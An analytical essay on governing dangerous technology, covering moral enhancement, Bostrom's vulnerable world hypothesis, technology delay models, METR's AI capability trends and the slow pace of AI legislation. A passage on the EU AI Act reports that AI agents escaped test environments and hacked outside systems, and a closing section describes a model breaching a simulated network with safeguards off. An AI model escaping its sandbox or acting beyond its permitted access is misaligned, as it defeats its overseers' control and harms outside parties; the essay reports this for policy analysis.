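John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, attacks premise 2 first. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010), he points to the film director Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 jumped on a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board and probably saved them all within minutes. He also points to vaccination, which wiped out smallpox after the disease had killed hundreds of millions. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that such chances to save lives are rare, while anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand and falls if one is removed. I find the reply convincing for individuals.

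Harris's main objection is that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would abolish freedom, and goodness with it. "There is no virtue in doing what you must", he writes. Persson and Savulescu reply that if earlier causes fully determine what people do, and people can still be free, then a treatment only changes which causes are at work. If earlier causes do not fully determine what people do, no treatment can be fully effective, and some freedom remains. Either way, they argue, a treated person would act for the same reasons as a good person does today.

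This answer works for someone who chooses to become kinder, but it doesn't settle who may treat people who refuse. Harris quotes an earlier paper in which Persson and Savulescu said that safe, effective enhancement should be compulsory, and a government would have to enforce that. The difficulty is clearest in their thought experiment about a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and stops anyone who is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape. (They don't expect anyone to build it.) Harris asked who would review such a machine. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, but the machine would also stop the assembly's members from legalizing the worst acts. They defend this limit on democracy by saying that Germans democratically elected Hitler in 1933, but President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, and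 his party never won a majority in a free election.

Harris would rather improve reasoning and knowledge. He argues that prejudice rests partly on false beliefs, that research saves lives every day, and that a catastrophe could as easily come from incompetence as from malice. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence matters but see no reason to choose between moral and cognitive enhancement. They add that people often know what is right and still don't do it, a problem that better reasoning alone may not solve.

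#### Who would run the improvement?

*Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson, 2014) objects that if people are too selfish to deal with climate change, they may also be too selfish to develop and use moral enhancement well. Savulescu and Persson had already discussed this as the "bootstrapping problem". They reply that applying enhancement is risky, but the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into it.

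A better reply is that flawed people can sometimes limit their own future behavior. A smoker who can't resist cigarettes can still throw them away on a good day, and a person who wants to be less violent might likewise choose a treatment. But this helps only people who already want to improve. A terrorist or a dictator would not volunteer, and a dictator could use the research to make subjects more obedient.

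### Stronger government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck, not care.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics would fail, because somebody would rediscover the method or leak it. People would keep destroying cities until governments confiscated the materials and watched everyone who might still have some.

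Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that almost everyone condemns.
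- No reliable mechanism solves the gravest problems between states.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
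| 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | A climate that warms by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A hidden flaw makes a seemingly sensible technology disastrous | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A miscalculation in 1954 makes Type 0 more plausible. An American hydrogen bomb test that year, which contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Nine years earlier, scientists had relied on similar calculations, which proved correct, to conclude that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

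#### Why Bostrom looks beyond better motives

Bostrom considers changing people's motives and finds it of little use against type 1. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilization if at least $m$ people used it. Nobody knows $m$, and each power of ten, from 1 up to $10^k$, is equally likely to contain it. If $N$ people are willing to use the weapon, the risk is

$$\frac{\log_{10} N}{k}.$$

Halving $N$ therefore removes only a fraction $0.30/\log_{10}N$ of the risk. If one person in a million is willing, $N$ is about 8,000 and the risk falls by about 8 percent, which agrees with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5 to 10 percent. A moral improvement that looked impressive in surveys would barely reduce this risk, because the danger comes from the worst few people.

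Better motives would help more with type 2a, where a few states make the decisions. Bostrom notes that Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from each other even if each could safely strike first. Kinder citizens might also support more cooperation between states, so Persson and Savulescu's remedy could still do some good.

#### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would make civilization generally able to survive black balls. The first is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing mass destruction, which would deal with type 1. The second is a global authority able to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, which would deal with type 2a. The world would need both if even one state refused to watch its own citizens. Type 0 would remain a risk, since well-coordinated people could still make a mistake.

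To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag". Software examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or around 1 percent of world output.

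He argues that governments may have to prepare in advance. If a blogger explains how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. They could build one beforehand and leave most of it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

#### The danger of lasting tyranny

Bostrom's remedy would make a state much better at enforcing its decisions without giving those in power any new reason for restraint. Past tyrannies have ended through revolt, defeat or the death of a ruler. A worldwide government that could watch everyone might face no revolt and have no foreign enemy. Even a national system could be dangerous. Facial recognition, which collects far less than a camera around every neck would, helped Chinese police contain protest.

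Bostrom accepts most of this. He writes that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government, and that stronger control within states may even have made past wars between them bloodier. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He offers a reason for surveillance and world government but gives no overall verdict on either, and says he leaves out most of the arguments against them because they are well known.

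He has two replies to the danger of tyranny. Designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and show officials only the information they need. Building the system carefully in calm times might also prevent a reckless project during a crisis.

The disagreement depends on three quantities. Let $v$ be the chance that a threat appears which only this system could stop, and $c$ the extra chance of lasting tyranny that the system creates. Let $T$ be how bad that tyranny would be, if devastation counts as 1. Leaving aside the system's other effects, it is worth building only if

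$$v > cT.$$

If $v$ is 5 percent and $T$ is 1, the extra chance of tyranny has to stay below 5 percent. If tyranny would be twice as bad as devastation, because survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, the limit falls to 2.5 percent. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but after democracy's decline since 2005, a claim that $c$ is small needs strong support. The economist Robin Hanson questions $v$ instead. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

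### Slower or reordered technology

A government that can't be improved quickly may still influence when dangerous technologies arrive. Bostrom has long recommended delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones, and a working paper titled *Differential technology development* turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders. In the published version, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renamed it and described three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

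- Safety technology makes a risky technology less likely to do harm, like the pump that kept water in steamboat boilers at the dock.
- Defensive technology limits the damage, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Low-emission energy is the paper's model case.

The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people eventually invent all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before the defense against it, and each year without the defense carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 10 percent. If researchers delay the dangerous technology by a year and speed up the defense by a year, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 6 percent. Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the technology arrived, it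 would be a waste of money.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. This is a milder form of the Collingridge dilemma, because planners don't need to predict every effect of a technology to see that cheaper uranium enrichment helps bomb makers, or that better monitoring of disease outbreaks helps almost everyone else. The approach fails when no good defense exists, because a delay then only postpones the danger.

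#### Learning before adopting

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that could bring large gains and serious harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a model that, in simplified form, makes these assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one. Both improve over time, and the new one improves faster.
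- The new technology may or may not be prone to disaster. If it is, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time, so every year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe.
- After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology suffers damage every year, in proportion to the technology's productivity.
- The sector may then be unable to go back to the old technology.

The rule in their *Online Appendix* (2024) amounts to a comparison for each sector. Let $N$ and $O$ be its yearly output with the new and the old technology, $g_N$ and $g_O$ their growth rates, and $\rho$ the rate at which society discounts the future. Let $\delta$ be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of $N$. The sector should use the new technology now if

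$$N-O \;\ge\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, $\mu$ is the current chance that the technology is prone to disaster, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The bracket is a trapped sector's total loss, which is the output it would have had with the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces.

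For an example, suppose the new technology starts out 20 percent more productive and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. Let $\rho$ be 10 percent, $\lambda$ 10 percent, $\eta$ one half, and $\mu$ 20 percent at the start. The two right-hand columns show the largest $\delta$ at which a sector should adopt:

| Years without disaster | Chance that it is prone to disaster | New technology improves 4% a year | New technology improves 8% a year |
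|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3% | 16.8 | 10.1 |

Low-risk sectors adopt first, and riskier ones follow as people learn. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a convex path. Waiting is valuable because the harm may be irreversible. If every sector could always switch back, each should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive.

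In the last column, surprisingly, faster progress calls for slower adoption. This year's gain from adopting is the same at either speed, but a trapped sector's damage grows with the technology. At 4 percent growth, the future net damage is worth about 17 times the first year's, and at 8 percent it is worth 50 times. The result applies only when the damage is so large that the technology would destroy more than it produces after a disaster. Otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper omitted this condition.

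Private firms adopt too soon because they don't pay for all the harm. In the example, a firm that expected to pay for half of it would adopt in year 10 if damages were 10.0 or less, while a firm that expected to pay for all of it would adopt only if they were 5.0 or less. A single tax on the technology helps but is generally not enough, because the right restriction differs between sectors. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the recommended policy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular sectors.

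The basic model often understates the drawbacks of waiting. It assumes that people learn and the technology improves over time, however few sectors adopt it. If people learned mainly by using the technology, a long delay would teach them little, and small trials would be better than waiting. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, also finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. But liability acts only after the harm, a weakness that matters most for large disasters.

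#### Rivals who do not slow down

The model describes one society that decides for itself. Suppose instead that two countries can each adopt a risky technology. Adopting earns a country 3 but causes an expected harm of 2 at home and 2 in the other country. Each country is better off by 1 if it adopts, whatever the other does. If both adopt, each earns 3 and suffers an expected harm of 4, so both are worse off than if neither had adopted.

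Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Today's plans to slow AI face the same difficulty.

The objection that rivals will pull ahead is strong against delaying a technology but much weaker against developing protections. A country loses little by developing a vaccine or a better detector while its rivals keep advancing the risky technology, and substitutes can make rivals more willing to accept a rule, as they did for CFCs. The disadvantage of delay also varies by sector, since a rival gains less military advantage when a country slows adoption of a risky technology in its courts or hospitals than in its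 laboratories.

### What each remedy supplies

| Remedy | Knowing | Deciding in time | Enforcing | Restraining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral enhancement | No | Perhaps, if voters accept sacrifices sooner | No | Yes, if it works |
| Preventive policing and global governance | What people do, but not hidden flaws in technology | Yes, between states | Yes | No |
| Differential technology development | Depends on it | Gains time | Some, through better detectors | No |
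| Gradual adoption | Yes, through experience | Gains time | Depends on it | No |

Of these remedies, only moral enhancement aims at restraint, and nobody knows how to do it. A compulsory program would also need the powerful state that Bostrom describes, run by people who had not themselves been enhanced. Constitutional checks are an older and better-tested restraint on power, but none of these proposals explains how to extend them to a world government. Bostrom's idea of requiring several bodies to approve each use of the surveillance system comes closest.

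The remedies also differ in how easily people could undo them, which was Collingridge's test for a decision made in ignorance. A government that delays a harmless technology loses a few years of benefits but can lift the restriction. A biological change to human motives might be hard to reverse, especially if parents passed it on to their children. A worldwide surveillance system would be even harder to undo, because the people running it could use it against anyone who tried to dismantle it. These differences are a good reason to try delay and protective technology first, and to prefer the narrower measures Bostrom himself suggests as a start, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and a few supervised suppliers of synthetic DNA.

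## AI capability and the speed of government since 2021

Before a government slows a technology down, it should find out whether the technology is advancing faster than the government can respond. AI is a good test case because researchers have compared models from 2019 onward on a single scale, and legislatures record the date of every bill.

### METR's doubling times

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark as solved or failed. They pay skilled engineers to attempt the tasks, and they time the successful attempts. They then run each model on every task several times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the engineers needed. A model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion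 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work. Models usually finish the tasks they can solve several times faster than people do.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of under 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which its rival Anthropic released in November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. In January METR (2026) recalculated how long the horizon takes to double, using a larger set of tasks:

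| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure includes older estimates for models released before 2023. The horizon has doubled about every seven months over the whole period and about every four months since 2023. The three-month figure for models since 2024 is less certain because it covers less time.

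The choice of tasks affects the measured speed of AI progress. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made progress since 2023 look faster, although most of the models were the same.

The 50 percent standard also hides variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the older set. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a model's horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a quarter as long as at 50 percent, and the horizon at near-perfect reliability is much shorter still. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow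 at similar rates, so a stricter standard changes the level gap a great deal but the speed gap very little.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, doubt that equal multiples of the time horizon mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI models and compares this with the time humans take. Difficulty rises steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they rated the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, the ratings rose along almost the same line as METR's.

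METR is also running out of tasks. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

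### Is progress at Anthropic speeding up?

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

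The main public evidence of this acceleration is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

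There are several reasons for caution:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes the models of all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR raises both points itself, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.
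- Some of the speedup may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers, from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

Readers can't fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check but said the details would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but not for keeping them from a government.

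Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best models' index scores began rising 90 percent faster. Companies began training models to reason step by step around the same time. So the gap between the speed of AI progress and the speed of government has probably widened at least once already, regardless of what happened at Anthropic after 2025.

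### Clean tasks and messy work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that charts like METR's badly mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, AI agents inside Google complete tasks that take people about 9 minutes, and those inside OpenAI complete tasks that take about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's engineers start each task with no background, while a company's own researchers know the code and may finish the same job in a fraction of the time. Real tasks are also vaguer than benchmark tasks.

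Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's data also show fast growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. Unless researchers had started giving them easier tasks, the length of task that agents could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled within seven months on this work too. Naam reports much slower growth at 80 percent reliability. Both can be true, since a model may quickly get better at tasks it used to fail but only slowly become dependable.

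Progress was also uneven across kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

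### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for risky ones, such as ranking job applicants. It had no rules for models that can do many tasks, which few people outside the field had used at the time.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, EU member states were already working on a section of the AI Act about general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

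The law then took effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers agreed on a delay the following spring.

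The Commission plans to use its new powers to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried in December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked outside systems. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. The drafters expected models to become dangerous after companies put them on the market, but these agents did their damage before that.

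### American states, Congress and the White House

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. A pending bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing program. Congress can act on AI when members agree about the harm. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, became law less than a year after its introduction in June 2024.

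Presidents can act quickly by executive order, but their successors can revoke those orders just as quickly. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

The states have done more than Congress:

- California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.
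- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million (The Paypers, November 2026).
- Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it is the first to require independent yearly audits, from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

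In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. If the measure had passed, states might have had few laws regulating AI.

Trump and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, December 2026). Only their reputations and their wish to stay on good terms with the administration hold the companies to these promises.

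### Forty months is ten doublings

In the earlier model of delay, a capability that doubles every $D$ months grows by a factor of $2^{L/D}$ during the $L$ months a rule takes. The AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. Over that time, the length of task that models complete would grow about 1,000-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 50-fold if it doubled every seven.

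The lower figure is fairer to the AI Act, because the four-month rate began only around 2023, after lawmakers had been at work for two years. The higher figure applies to a law that takes as long from now on. The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison with other rules:

| Rule | Period counted | Months | Growth at 7 months | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force | 40 | 52 times | 1,024 times |
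| EU rules on general-purpose models | Political deal to enforcement powers | 32 | 24 times | 256 times |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction to effect | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
| Illinois audits | Signing to first audits | 18 | 6 times | 23 times |
| California SB 53 | Introduction to effect | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| White House accord | Signing to December deadline | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

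The rules that passed faster require less. California passed its law in a year, after dropping the provisions that had sunk SB 1047, and the White House secured its accord in an afternoon because it was voluntary. If lawmakers can act quickly only when they require little, the speed gap is larger for strong rules than the table suggests.

If AI progress accelerated further, the time horizon would grow much more during any given delay. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on Epoch's capability index goes with one doubling of the time horizon. If so, an index that rises twice as fast would halve the doubling time and square the growth factor over the same period. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 8-fold at four months per doubling and 64-fold at two months. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't establish that this is happening across the industry, for which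 METR's own figure is 1.4.

Like Moore's Law, these numbers don't measure how much more dangerous the technology became. The leading models of 2023 and early 2024 were also moving through the 2-to-30-minute range that Nguyen and Fithian found nearly flat, so the horizon probably exaggerates progress in the months when European negotiators were finishing their text.

The Act's ban on social scoring has aged much better than its computing threshold for the riskiest models. Slow lawmaking caused only part of the delay in enforcement. Of the 32 months between the deal on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce it, 24 were a waiting period that lawmakers wrote into the Act so that companies and regulators could prepare, and they could have made it shorter.

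### What governments can know and enforce

The level gap has no agreed unit, but comparing three public bodies gives some idea of how well governments can cope with current models.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

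| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | About 125 staff for all its work on AI (2025) |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand it since August 2026 |
| Can keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes, in the EU |

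Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in total in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Most of that pays for data centers, which a testing body doesn't need. OpenAI's figures on its staff allow a fairer comparison. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate the American center's $10 million would pay for the agents of about 17 researchers and leave nothing for their salaries. The British institute's whole budget would cover about 150. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a government might have to.

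Britain's institute shows that a public body can still learn a great deal on such a budget. It tests leading models with their safeguards switched off and publishes results within weeks of a release. But it does so with the companies' permission, and no British law requires them to cooperate or to act on its findings. The EU has the legal power, but it has fewer specialists and almost no experience using that power. The American center has neither the power nor the money. Each government has part of what it needs, but none can both learn what the models can do and enforce rules on the companies.

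Much of what the public knows about the speed of AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to review its work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating its research. After seeing the private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). A regulator who relied only on Anthropic's report would not have known this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so a system that examines only products on sale would not cover them.

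### Amodei's diagnosis

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks the measures governments have begun to take are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. In a year, task length grows 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 3-fold if it doubles every seven.

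Amodei explains the delay as Collingridge does, and cites him. In 2023 and 2024 AI's dangers were still in the future, so nobody knew which tests or safeguards a law should require, and a detailed law might have missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required companies to disclose more. Amodei thinks the situation changed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview proved that frontier models were a serious danger to computer security, and he thinks binding rules are now due.

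On this account, governments were slow partly because well-informed advisers, including Anthropic, told them to wait. In 2024 Anthropic gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support, even after lawmakers amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's objections. The advice may have been sensible at the time, but it means slow legislatures weren't the only cause of the year Amodei says was lost.

He also worries about restraining government power. A government with an army of autonomous drones would not need soldiers, who might refuse an unlawful order, and AI could piece together every citizen's private life from data that is already legal to collect. The people who wrote existing civil liberties law didn't anticipate either. He fears that slow government will delay AI's benefits in other fields. New drugs take seven or eight years to pass through regulators, and he expects the system to become overloaded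 if AI multiplies the number of candidates.

Amodei runs a company that the rules he favors would govern, and Anthropic has promised to pay for a campaign for its own legislative proposal. Costly testing requirements could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, and talk of a "country of geniuses" helps to sell shares in a company that was then preparing to go public. But the rules would also cover Anthropic's best models and could block their release. His interest is a good reason to check his claims against other evidence. The dates of the laws support his claims, and so do METR's doubling times, at least for tasks that a program can check. His forecast that scaling may produce the country of geniuses within a year or two is much less certain, because models are still weaker at judgment and messy work.

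### Does slow diffusion leave time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, think this way of measuring the gap starts at the wrong stage. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes three stages: researchers invent methods, such as large language models; companies turn the methods into products; and people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and AI affects society only through the last two.

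Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rebuilt the buildings and reorganized the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt. They reject drastic measures to control a future superintelligence because they think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. On this view, the relevant $D$ is the doubling time of adoption, and 40 months for a law is less of a problem.

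#### Jobs and workplaces

The figures on use mostly support them. Four years after ChatGPT's release, and after several more generations of models, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, although the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms (Fortune, December 2026, citing the Census Bureau). In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 16 percent of American employees said they used AI at work every day.

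The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI caused this gap, some of its effects arrive within years rather than decades and reach the people who have had the least time to prepare. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people there also lost ground in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November 2026). The labor market has not yet changed faster than a government could respond, so on employment the evidence so far favors Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

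#### AI research

Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. The people who invent the models are also the first to use them, so a new method can speed up the next one before it spreads through the economy. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents, measured by its price, rose 62 percent between September and October 2026. If METR is right that AI already causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, a handful of companies can widen the speed gap even if hospitals and law firms don't change how they work.

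Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that humans still decide what to work on and judge the results, and the tests by METR and Epoch AI support this. But this reliance on humans reflects a limit on AI capability, so it gives governments time only while that limit lasts, and nobody knows how long that will be.

#### Cyberattacks

Slow adoption of AI protects people least from harms that a single user can cause. A hospital that has never adopted AI can lose its records to an attacker who uses it. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without help, at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Still, no AI model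 had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until that April.

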